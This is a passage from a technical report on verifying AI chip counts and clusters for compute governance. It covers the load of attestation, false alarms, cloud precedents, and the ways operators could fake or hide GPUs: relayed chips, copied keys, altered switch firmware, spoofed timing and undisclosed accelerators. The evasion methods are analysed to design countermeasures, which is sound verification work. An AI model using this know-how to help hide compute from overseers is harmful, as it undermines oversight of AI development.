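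The signature checks take more computing power. A sample result from Intel's attestation service lists three certificate chains for each GPU: one for the GPU's own report, one for the reference values for its driver, and one for the reference values for its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card (Intel, 2026). It also gives each chain's revocation status. A verifier that kept nothing between reports would therefore check roughly 20 signatures per GPU, including those on the revocation service's replies.

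NVIDIA's chips sign with a stronger, slower version of ECDSA than the one a laptop verifies in 0.079 ms, so the processor figures below allow 1 ms per signature.

| Load for one million GPUs | Every 5 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per second | 3,333 | 278 | 12 |
| Incoming evidence | 267 Mbit/s | 22 Mbit/s | 0.9 Mbit/s |
| Evidence to store per year | 1,050 TB | 88 TB | 3.7 TB |
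| Processor cores, checking 20 signatures per report | 67 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Processor cores, checking one signature per report | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The verifier can get close to checking only one signature per report by caching what it has already verified. NVIDIA organizes its reference values by product and software version, according to its *API Documentation*, so a million identical GPUs with the same driver need only one copy. A GPU's certificate chain also stays the same until its firmware changes.

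Revocation status is harder to cache because NVIDIA can revoke a certificate at any time. Each GPU has its own certificate, so refreshing the status of a million GPUs takes at least a million queries to NVIDIA's revocation service. That is about 12 queries per second if the regulator refreshes daily, but 3,333 if it refreshes with every five-minute report.

These figures assume that reports arrive evenly. If the regulator challenged all the GPUs at once, 10 GB of evidence would arrive together, and 67 cores would need about five minutes to check the 20 million signatures. Switches, CPUs and network cards also add to the load. At the earlier estimate of up to 234 reports per rack, a million GPUs and their supporting equipment would produce about 3.25 million reports per round, more than three times the load in the table.

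Checking the topology takes little computing. A million GPUs fill about 13,900 racks, each with 1,296 NVLink connections. If both ends reported every link, the verifier would have to match 36 million entries. At a microsecond each, this would take one core 36 seconds. At 50 bytes per entry, the tables would add 1.8 GB per round. The obstacle is that current devices don't sign such tables for a whole rack.

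Storage is cheap too. A year of five-minute evidence takes up 1,050 TB, which would cost less than €20,000 to store at the hard-drive price behind the earlier gateway estimate. Most of it is repetitive, because a GPU with unchanged firmware sends the same hashes each time. If only the 32-byte nonce and the 96-byte signature change, the verifier can store those 128 bytes per report and one copy of the rest, which reduces the total to about 13 TB.

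A regulator has good reason to keep this evidence. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing attestation evidence so that an auditor can replay past checks or apply a different policy to the same evidence. If NVIDIA disclosed a firmware flaw in June, a regulator could find out which GPUs had been running that firmware in March.

### What aggregation reduces

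Aggregate signatures cut the verifier's work substantially only if the devices check one another's reports and sign a common statement. If the verifier still receives every full report, replacing a 96-byte signature in 10 KB of evidence saves about 1% of the data.

| Part of the work | With one aggregate signature on a common statement |
|---|---|
| Receiving evidence | Falls from 10 GB per round to about 125 KB, mostly the bitmap of signers |
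| Certificate chains | One check per GPU at enrolment, and another after each firmware update |
| Revocation | No change, because the verifier still has to remove revoked keys |
| Reference values | The devices compare the hashes, but the verifier still has to keep the policy up to date |
| Topology | No change, unless a succinct proof also covers the neighbour lists |
| Storage | Falls to about 13 GB per year at five-minute intervals, but someone has to keep the full reports for later audits |
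| Failures | No change |

Separate reports with the repeated parts removed take up about 1,000 times as much storage, but 13 TB a year is still cheap to store.

### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose one report in a million fails although nothing is wrong. A million GPUs reporting every five minutes would then produce 288 false alarms a day. If each took an inspector half an hour to resolve, the regulator would need 18 full-time inspectors. Hourly reports would produce 24 false alarms a day, and daily reports would produce one. Reporting frequency therefore affects staffing needs much more than computing needs.

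False alarms also tend to arrive together. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) reports that most attestation failures in its data centres come from bugs in software rollouts. A regulator could receive 20,000 failures in an hour because an operator installed a new driver before the regulator had the driver's reference values. Grouping the failures by measurement would let the regulator handle them as one case.

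*PRA-TLS* summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues with Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, and a Linux feature that records which files a machine runs. Unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms, and the researchers found five ways for an attacker to avoid detection. A regulator that loosened its policy to reduce false alarms could easily help attackers avoid detection.

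Operators have more to lose from a mistaken verdict. Trusted Computing Group says that large AI machines have almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures can leave a whole machine idle, and that one wrong signal can lead to hardware worth millions being scrapped. It wants nearly all attestation failures to reflect real problems before anyone scraps machines over them. A regulator should therefore request a second report immediately after a failure, and send an inspector only if that one also fails or never arrives.

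### What cloud companies already do

Google's machines often contain several roots of trust, for example one for the main CPU and another for a network card. Before assigning a job to a machine, the scheduler challenges all of them and compares the answers with a policy written for that machine. The policy lists each root of trust's identity, firmware, expected measurements and physical position. Control software updates the policy after every repair or upgrade.

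Google stores each machine's signed policy on that machine so that outages don't stop work. The verifier keeps its own copies of the public keys and revocation lists, so it needs no outside service while it checks a machine. A machine that fails the check gets no customer jobs, and Google's repair system automatically tries to reinstall its software. If failures rise during a software rollout, Google's systems halt the rollout and alert engineers.

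Google also uses a method that needs no verifier at the time of the check. It gives each machine an encrypted credential, which a security chip called Titan decrypts only if the machine has started the intended software. Machines check each other's certificates before exchanging traffic, so a machine without its credential can't take part. When Google fixes a serious flaw, it issues new credentials that only updated machines can decrypt, and revokes the old ones.

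This would suit a regulator with a small budget, who would only have to issue a credential after each software update. However, one threat Google lists is an attacker who taps the connection between the CPU and Titan to steal the decrypted credential. A dishonest operator owns that connection and has years to attack it.

Microsoft says its Azure cloud has millions of servers, with thousands more added every day and thousands undergoing maintenance. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, each Azure cluster has its own Host Attestation Service. Each server sends the service a record of how it started, and the service checks this against a policy before allowing the server to handle customer data. If the check fails, Microsoft blocks nearly all communication with the server and must finish investigating before the server can rejoin. Microsoft says a separate security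 design, Cerberus, checks the firmware of a server's components against a list of authorised versions and passes a measurement to the same service.

If 10,000 Azure servers attested on a typical day, Microsoft would handle about one attestation every nine seconds. The example regulator would handle 100 times as many if machines reported daily, and about 29,000 times as many if they reported every five minutes. Azure's practice is therefore a good precedent for checking machines when they join or return, but a weak one for checking them continuously. Neither Google's nor Microsoft's description gives a failure rate, a false-alarm rate or an example of an outage that attestation caused.

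Keylime is a better precedent for continuous checking. An agent on each machine collects signed evidence, and a separate verifier notifies other machines if the evidence breaks the policy. In tests described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in less than a second. It took about three seconds to revoke the server's key and cut its encrypted connections to the others. This speed would matter much more to a customer whose data is at risk than to a regulator that reads a running count of operations, because the count includes work done between reports.

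### Verification services from NVIDIA and Intel

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service returns a signed result that other software can check. NVIDIA claims that the service can handle data centres with thousands of GPUs without slowing down, but gives no throughput figure. The service collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks, so a regulator that used it would give NVIDIA a record of which GPUs the regulator inspected and when.

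Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request. For a million GPUs reporting every five minutes, this cuts requests from 3,333 to 417 per second. The number of signatures stays the same because each GPU still sends its own report. The reply contains one overall verdict and about 2 KB of details for each GPU.

By default, Intel forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service responds too slowly, the verifier's nonce may expire before the check finishes, and the client has to try again. A regulator would need to distinguish such delays from an operator's refusal to answer. NVIDIA announced in an advisory notice that its attestation services would require an access key from August 2025, but Intel's guide from June 2026 still describes the key as optional. According to Intel, NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without a key and may limit the number of requests.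 Intel's local verifier reduces dependence on NVIDIA's service.

In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) made Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for GPU owners, generally available. The owner installs an open-source agent on each server. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, errors and the state of the NVLink connections to NVIDIA's cloud. It also collects signed evidence from the GPUs, which the attestation service checks daily or on demand. NVIDIA supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the other monitoring functions on Hopper.

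NVIDIA said in a press release of 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them attested daily, the verifier would receive little more than one report per second. NVIDIA also said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the service, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. It will continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

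This is the closest existing arrangement to an outside party checking a large fleet, although the US government would rely on a private company's tool. The software can't disable a GPU and was optional when first released, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user. NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the wider requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

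Fleet Intelligence adds little to the proof of topology. Its signed evidence covers a GPU's identity and firmware, but the data on the GPU's links passes through an agent on the operator's server. An operator who controls that server could send fake link data alongside the genuine evidence.

### When the operator and verifier are opponents

Google's policies work because Google decides what each machine should contain and run. A regulator would have to get much of this information from the operator. It can get the approved firmware hashes from the manufacturer, but only the operator can explain why a particular server now has a different network card.

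Reinstalling software is a sensible repair for a cloud company, which mainly wants the machine back in service, but it can destroy evidence a regulator needs. If an operator ran altered firmware and then let its repair system overwrite it, the next report would be clean. The regulator should require a signed report of the failed state before any reinstallation, and treat a failure without one as a reason to inspect the server. Microsoft investigates a server before readmitting it, which is closer to what a regulator needs, but the investigators work for the server's owner.

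Cloud companies can also respond to a failed attestation by withholding work. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody checks them. A regulator doesn't assign jobs, but it could withhold approval for a cluster's encryption keys. To keep its own outages from stopping training runs, it could store signed approvals on site, as Google does. If approvals were valid for a week, the regulator's servers could go offline for several days without interrupting training, but a cheater could also keep running until the current approval expired.

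A cloud company mostly has to satisfy itself that its verifier works, while a treaty verifier has to convince a rival state. Audits can help. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes the service as robust, but reports a coding error, which Microsoft fixed, that could have led it to validate attestation data incorrectly. A similar error in a treaty's only verifier could pass a million altered GPUs at once. Each side could instead write its own verifier and run it on the same evidence. Each verifier would need at most 67 cores, which the parties could easily afford.

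## Chips that are counted but are not there

A verifier can count too many chips even if its software has no bugs, because it checks signatures, and an operator may be able to produce a valid signature for a GPU that is not in the cluster. A chip reported this way is a false member.

The most likely reason to fake chips is to account for real ones that have gone elsewhere. In the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that three men diverted AI servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas where a Southeast Asian buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. In August 2025, compliance staff from the manufacturer, Super Micro, recorded a count of 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to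 China*. Prosecutors say that before a later government inspection, cameras filmed a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

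Non-working replicas can't sign anything, so a single challenge to each server would have exposed them. To pass remote attestation, an operator would need replicas that can sign a response.

An operator might also invent GPUs to make a large job look less intensive. If a job keeps 4,000 GPUs fully busy and the operator reports it as running on 16,000, each appears to run at 25% of capacity, which could pass for a service with quiet hours instead of a training run. Invented GPUs would also raise any limit that grows with the number of chips. If outside bandwidth were limited to 62.5 kbit/s per chip, the 12,000 invented GPUs would raise the cluster's limit by 750 Mbit/s.

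An operator can create false members in three ways:

- *Relaying.* A genuine GPU sits at another site, and the operator forwards the verifier's challenges to it. This requires no attack on the chip.
- *Copying a key.* The operator extracts a GPU's keys and loads them into software that answers in its place. The GPU itself can be anywhere, or destroyed.
- *Doubling up.* One GPU answers for itself and also does the work that the verifier demands of an identity with a copied key.

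### Unique keys and duplicate checks

In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. For GPUs, the central authority is the manufacturer, which certifies one key for each chip. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must find and revoke lost or stolen identities. This is much harder for GPUs, because an operator that has copied a key won't report the theft.

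The verifier can start by rejecting any identity that appears twice in a round. This is the same check that catches one Hopper server answering for another, but applied across all sites and operators. It also catches a copied key if the original GPU is still reporting. Even if the copy and the original report on different days, their running counts of operations will soon be inconsistent.

An identity that appears only once passes the check, even if it belongs to a relayed GPU that only the declared site reports, or comes from a copied key whose original GPU isn't reported. The check still limits how many GPUs an operator can falsely count, because each false member needs its own certified key. An operator that has only ever had access to 10,000 GPUs can't report 12,000.

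### A challenge that every chip must meet at once

The verifier can detect one GPU doing the work of two by demanding work that takes up the whole chip. It must test all the identities at the same time, because a single machine can pass for any number of them by taking the tests one after another. Nethermind's *The Sybil Attack* restates this result, which is Douceur's second lemma.

Suppose a cluster consists of NVIDIA B200 GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Alpay and Alpay, lists 178 GiB of memory for the B200, or about 191 GB, and a peak measured reading speed of 6,986 GB/s. A challenge could work as follows:

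1. The verifier sends a nonce to all GPUs at all declared sites at the same moment.
2. Each GPU fills 160 GB of its memory with data derived from the nonce and its own identity.
3. It reads the whole block 200 times, in an order that depends on what it has read so far, and signs a hash of the result.

One pass takes 160 ÷ 6,986 = 0.023 seconds, so 200 passes take about 4.6 seconds. A real challenge would be slower, because unpredictable reads don't reach the peak speed. The verifier sets a deadline of six seconds to allow for network delays and slow chips.

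| GPUs doing the work | Identities they answer for | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 s | 1.4 s to spare |
| 1 | 2 | 9.2 s | 3.2 s late |
| 2 | 3 | 6.9 s | 0.9 s late |
| 4 | 5 | 5.7 s | 0.3 s to spare |

Because the deadline leaves a margin, the four GPUs in the last row can share the work of a fifth and still finish on time. In general, if an honest GPU needs time t and the deadline is D, then N GPUs can answer for up to N × D/t identities. With these numbers, the operator could overstate the size of its cluster by up to 31%.

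A longer challenge shrinks this error because network delays stay the same. With 2,000 passes, an honest GPU needs 45.8 seconds. A deadline of 46.5 seconds limits the overstatement to about 1.5%, or 1,500 false members in a cluster of 100,000. The GPUs may vary too much in speed for such a tight deadline. In *SybilControl* (2012), a scheme in which the computers of a network set one another puzzles, the time limit also has to let the slowest honest user finish.

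An operator could also pass off fast chips as a larger number of slower ones. A B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as an H100 and reads it about 2.3 times as fast, so one B200 with two copied H100 keys could pass as two H100s. The verifier also needs a test that identifies the chip model.

The verifier also has to check the answers. It could repeat the work for 300 randomly chosen identities on its own B200, which would take just under four hours. If 1% of the answers were wrong, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

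The operator loses little computing time if the job can pause. Moving 160 GB to the CPU's memory and back over PCIe takes about five seconds, so a daily challenge would take 51 seconds in total, or 0.06% of the day. If the job needed a ten-minute restart instead, the loss would be 0.7%.

### Measured memory and timing probes

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built and tested four probes for a verifier that trusts neither the server nor the GPU:

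- hash puzzles that need a lot of memory and that the GPU solves by trial and error
- puzzles built from large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI
- long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result
- a large block of random data that must stay in the GPU's own memory, and that the GPU hashes with a nonce whenever the verifier asks

The hash puzzles and calculation chains ran on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and the matrix puzzles and memory test ran on an H100. Language models running on the same GPU slowed the puzzles measurably, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The time a hash or matrix puzzle takes depends heavily on luck, so the verifier needs many samples. The calculation chains gave much more consistent times.

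The memory test is the best suited to counting chips. With a 60 GB block on the H100, answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. When Monfared and colleagues loaded a 72-billion-parameter model beside the block, part of the block no longer fitted and the answer was noticeably late. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one that answered for two identities would need to hold two 60 GB blocks and keep at least 40 GB elsewhere. If the delay is proportional to the amount of data kept elsewhere, the answer should take over 230 ms longer.

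The memory test used little power and barely slowed the language models, but it permanently occupied three quarters of the GPU's memory. Few operators would accept that during training, which is a reason to prefer a short challenge that fills the memory and then releases it.

Monfared and colleagues report no rates for false alarms or missed cheating, and they describe the probes as statistical indicators, not proof. They also acknowledge that an operator can pass the work to another GPU of the same model. A simultaneous challenge therefore shows a verifier how much hardware the operator can use at that moment, but not which chips did the work or where they are.

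### Ties to the neighbours

A relayed GPU passes the memory challenge easily, because forwarding the messages adds only milliseconds to a test that lasts many seconds. A bandwidth challenge over its links is much harder to pass. If the operator has moved one GPU of an NVL72 rack to another city, another device has to send and receive data at NVLink speed over the 18 cables to the switch chips, under the missing GPU's identity.

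A neighbouring GPU can't easily stand in for a missing one. If it used nine of its links for its own identity and nine for the missing GPU's, each identity would reach only half the expected bandwidth, and each switch would report one neighbour too few. The verifier should test the whole rack at once, during the memory challenge, so that no GPU can use its links or memory to support a false identity.

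If the operator moves a whole rack to another site, its internal links still work and all 72 GPUs still pass. This is the binding problem on a larger scale, so the verifier has to test the links between racks. If all 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack send at their full scale-out speed, the operator has to carry 115 Tbit/s between the sites, 72 times the capacity of the cable in the two-building example. Distance bounding could in principle also detect the move if GPU response times varied less.

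### Timing fingerprints

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and some researchers use the differences to identify a GPU without relying on its keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* does this by timing how long each streaming multiprocessor (a group of cores) takes to read from different parts of memory. The resulting table of delays reflects where each group sits on the chip.

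Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs of different models. They kept one, an RTX 5090, fully loaded for six hours and recorded its table about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every table had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. They also compared this GPU with an RTX PRO 6000. The two chips have 358 streaming multiprocessors in total, and a simple classifier assigned the measurements from every one of them to the correct chip.

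This result provides little evidence about whether the method can tell apart the GPUs in a cluster. The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are different products, with 170 and 188 streaming multiprocessors, whereas a cluster contains thousands of GPUs of the same model. The paper leaves that case to earlier research.

The same kind of measurement does help identify the GPU model. A B200 consists of two chips in one package, and reads that crossed from one to the other took about 30 cycles longer. The H200, from the same generation as the H100, showed a similar split in read times but had 132 streaming multiprocessors, compared with the B200's 148. The older V100 showed no split.

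Alpay and Alpay also timed network connections from known places to the rented machines. For the B200, 168 usable measuring points gave a position within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The other results were much weaker. The V100's estimated position was within 270 km of the claimed site, and for another machine the method ruled out only nine of the 11 false locations. These tests can show that something at the site answered, but the fingerprint is needed to show that it was the right GPU.

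Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested GPUs of the same model. They propose using fingerprints instead of keys in location checks, so that an operator can't move a GPU and leave behind a decoy that holds its key. In their method, threads on different parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs from chip to chip. The verifier sends a fresh seed that sets which threads race and how long they wait. Like a nonce, the seed prevents replays.

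The experiment used 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. Matching a single new run against the stored ones identified the right GPU in 98.8% of cases. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 98.5%. The true error rate could therefore still be 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong results in each check of 100,000 GPUs. Mix-ups may also be more common among 100,000 candidates than among 24.

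The manufacturer would also have to record each GPU's response to every seed before selling it. With a new seed every day for five years and eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, this would take nearly 12 hours per GPU at 2.9 seconds a run. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that an attacker can't simulate a chip.

A verifier that uses response time to locate the GPU has a further weakness. An operator that makes the 2.9-second run 1% faster, for example by overclocking, gains 29 ms, which is enough to hide a move of 2,900 km.

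### Counting when some keys have leaked

Researchers with physical access have recovered attestation keys from some trusted hardware, so a verifier should expect a few of a cluster's keys to leak.

If every GPU signs its own report, each copied key adds at most one GPU to the count. Suppose N different identities pass the duplicate check and the operator has copied at most L keys. At least N − L of the keys then exist only inside their own chips, so the operator has at least N − L genuine GPUs. With 100,000 identities and 20 copied keys, that is 99,980. An aggregate signature gives the same result, because a copied key still adds only one signer to the bitmap. But in a tree like SEDA's, where parents report totals, one copied key near the top could add thousands of GPUs that don't exist.

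Only the operator knows L. Inspectors can estimate it by choosing 300 identities at random and asking to see each GPU. They would need to connect each one to their own test machine, cut off from the operator's network, and have it sign a nonce there, since a serial-number sticker proves little. If all 300 pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the identities are false, and that at least about 99,000 of the GPUs are therefore present.

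A flaw that made keys easy to extract from every chip of one model would move L towards N, and the signatures alone would be almost no evidence of the count. A leak of the manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because the operator could certify as many identities as it liked. The verifier could counter this by accepting only identities on a list that the manufacturer filed when it made the chips.

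The simultaneous challenge sets a minimum chip count even if the operator has copied every key. If 100,000 identities all answered the 46-second version on time, and the verifier had confirmed that no faster chips were doing the work, the operator had at least 98,500 B200s running at that moment.

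## Accelerators that are never disclosed

The simultaneous challenge sets a minimum on the cluster's size, because chips that don't exist can't do the work. But an operator trying to stay below a size threshold can leave real chips out of the attestation, and those chips never receive a challenge.

### Why signatures can't set a maximum

No collection of signatures can prove that a cluster has at most N chips, however strong the cryptography. The argument has three premises:

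1. The verifier decides from a record, which consists of its own challenges and the messages that come back.
2. An undisclosed accelerator sends no messages.
3. The disclosed chips send the same messages whether or not an undisclosed one exists.

A cluster of 16,000 chips produces the same record as a cluster with those 16,000 chips and 4,000 more that never attest, so a verifier cannot distinguish the two from the record. A rule that accepts 99% of honest operators also accepts 99% of operators hiding 4,000 chips, and a stricter rule rejects both equally often. Aggregate signatures and succinct proofs don't change this, since they only condense the same record. This is true even if no key has leaked and every disclosed chip runs approved firmware.

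Any way around this problem has to make one of the premises false. Future chips could be designed so that they have to communicate to remain useful. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation of compliance, which a hidden chip would also have to request. A few of the operator's own chips could issue the confirmations while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then learn about every chip that requested a confirmation, without gaining the power to switch any of them off. But this requires tamper-proof hardware, which Baker and colleagues consider a major technical challenge, and it would not cover chips that operators already own.

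For those chips, the verifier needs disclosed devices that react to a hidden neighbour, or evidence from outside the protocol.

### Accounting for every port

A hidden chip can do fast joint work with the disclosed chips only if it is connected to them, and that connection has to use a port on one of them. In a Hopper server, each of the eight H100s has 18 NVLink connections, all to the four switch chips on the same board. Suppose every GPU and switch chip signs a statement listing the device at the far end of each of its ports. If a hidden GPU had an NVLink path to any of the eight, at least one of these statements would list a device that hasn't been disclosed. If none does, there is no hidden chip on that NVLink network.

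The same reasoning works for a closed group of any size, but the verifier has to know where the group can extend. According to NVIDIA, operators can't join two H100 boards by NVLink. The previous generation, the A100, allows sixteen NVLink connections between two boards, so a verifier would have to follow them to the second board and its eight GPUs.

Each of the eight H100s connects to the server's PCIe bus as well as to NVLink, and can send 64 GB/s over PCIe. An undisclosed accelerator in another PCIe slot could exchange data with the H100s through the CPU while every statement about NVLink remained true. The server's operating system lists the devices on the bus, but the operator controls that system and could remove the accelerator from the list.

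Such a list is harder to interpret for boards with B200 GPUs, because it includes four ConnectX-7 network devices that belong to a single component built into the board to manage the switch chips. NVIDIA uses the same hardware for this component as for ordinary network cards, and distinguishes them by information it programs in during production. A verifier that doesn't check this information could mistake a working network card for part of the board.

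The network cards connect to the scale-out network, so the accounting has to cover every layer of switches out to the edge of the site. A server's eight cards have a combined speed of 400 GB/s, so it could send the 800-gigabyte update from the earlier 400-billion-parameter example to an undisclosed server in two seconds.

All of this fails if one disclosed device gives a false report. For example, a switch with altered firmware could report an 800 Gbit/s port as unused while a hidden cable connected to it carries the update in eight seconds. Two groups of chips that compute for ten seconds per step would then spend 56% of their time computing if they exchanged updates after every step, and 93% if they exchanged them every ten steps. The update is the same size whether 1,000 or 50,000 chips produced it.

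Port accounting therefore rules out undisclosed chips on fast links if every statement is true, but a single false statement could hide any number of them. Random inspection would help little, since an inspector would have to examine 95% of the ports to have a 95% chance of finding the one with the only false statement. Even if every statement is true, port accounting covers only fast links, and training across several sites can work over slow ones. A few compromised members could also carry updates between the cluster and a hidden one, as in the bridging objection to fixed sets.

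### What the work and the electricity imply

If an operator declares a training run, the verifier can ask whether the disclosed chips could have finished it in the time. A run of W operations over a period T needs

W / (F × u × T)

chips, where F is a chip's peak speed and u its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves. Suppose 16,000 H100s supposedly performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. They would have needed a utilisation of 61%. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50%, and at that rate the run would have taken about 19,500 chips. The verifier would have good reason to ask about the other 3,500.

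An answer might well exist, because utilisation is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. If disclosed chips really achieve u and the verifier tolerates anything up to a ceiling c, then N disclosed chips can conceal the help of up to

N × (c/u − 1)

others. With 16,000 chips, a true utilisation of 50% and a ceiling of 55%, that is 1,600 chips. If the true figure is 40% and the verifier allows 90%, it is 20,000, more than the whole declared cluster. Baker and colleagues, who developed this kind of accounting to find undeclared work on *declared* chips, suggest that a verifier could set an efficient standard and help honest operators reach it.

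ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies the same calculation to a country. It estimates that China's AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Dividing by an assumed utilisation of 55% gives about 431,000, and adding roughly 128,000 for training brings the total to around 558,000, which ChinaTalk calls a minimum. Assuming 40% utilisation would raise the 431,000 to 592,500, and assuming 70% would lower it to about 339,000. More importantly, the estimate starts from the output of declared work, so it can reveal hidden chips that contributed to that work but not chips used only for secret work.

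A hidden chip has to draw power, and meters on a site's supply lines register the power of every chip connected to them. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of thumb of about one kilowatt per H100, so 16,000 of them need about 16 megawatts. If the verifier can predict that figure only to within 10%, about 1,600 more could go undetected.

The power prediction depends on what the disclosed chips were doing. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to its clock speed and also depends on cooling and the type of calculation. An operator could run its disclosed chips at a lower speed, where they do more work per watt, and use the saved power for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues also advise inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

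A megawatt also supports more computing power with each generation of chips. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres, estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. If the old chips stay, the additional 158 megawatts would support 705,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4,500 per megawatt, compared with 840 today. The 1.6 megawatts of uncertainty could then hide about 7,100 H100-equivalents of new chips.

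An analyst without access to a site's power meters can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. According to TechSpot, its estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on fan speed. A site that appears to use 16 megawatts might therefore use 32, and the extra 16 megawatts would be enough for another 16,000 H100s.

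Network traffic is the weakest evidence of how many accelerators a site has. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would make it hard to export the results of secret work but wouldn't monitor the work itself. The table applies each type of evidence to a declared site with 16,000 H100s.

| Evidence | Assumption | Undisclosed chips it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | Every statement is true | None on fast links |
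| Ports | One statement is false | No limit |
| Output | 50% utilisation, 55% allowed | 1,600, plus any doing secret work |
| Output | 40% utilisation, 90% allowed | 20,000, plus any doing secret work |
| Metered power | Prediction within 10% | 1,600 H100s, or 7,100 H100-equivalents of newer chips |
| Cooling seen from above | Estimate out by a factor of two | 16,000 H100s |
| Outside traffic | All of it passes through the gateway | No limit |

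### Counting chips from the outside

A census starts with the number of chips manufactured. If manufacturers have made P chips, A of them attest at declared sites and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of D, then at most P − A − D can be hidden. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres partly because the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note, for example, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

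The present count is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located about three million of them (15%) in a search that covered only large facilities, and had traced 15.7 million (78%) to their owners. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

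The bound could be too low, because known owners may be hiding chips. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from a national company whose purchases are on record. Epoch AI's search gives no location for about 17 million chips, even where it gives an owner.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI counts public allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of the computing power it estimates China had legally imported or produced. This figure could overstate smuggling, because few of the allegations have gone through a court and some of the chips may never have reached China. But journalists and authorities probably miss most smuggling, and Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher.

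A registry of serial numbers would make undisclosed accelerators easier to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge. If inspectors picked 3,000 chips at random from a complete register of 20.2 million and found every one, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were missing. Up to about 20,000 chips could still be missing, and reducing that limit to 1,000 would take about 60,000 checks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in use would be a challenge, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them retroactively.

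Hardware failures would shrink a hidden cluster over time, which helps the registry. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month for IBM. At those rates, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would have 200 to 500 faults in its first month. Sending faulty chips to the manufacturer would reveal their serial numbers. If the operator could not repair or replace any chips, only about 30 to 60% would still work after two years. Operators can fix many faults themselves, so the real decline would be slower.

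### The smallest data centre a satellite can find

Inspectors can search for the buildings that house chips missing from the register. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *design information verification* includes visits during construction to check for hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at AI data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that, to find secret nuclear facilities elsewhere, the agency's inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence services and their own limited information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise treats covert projects as a separate problem in its list of 28 verification mechanisms.

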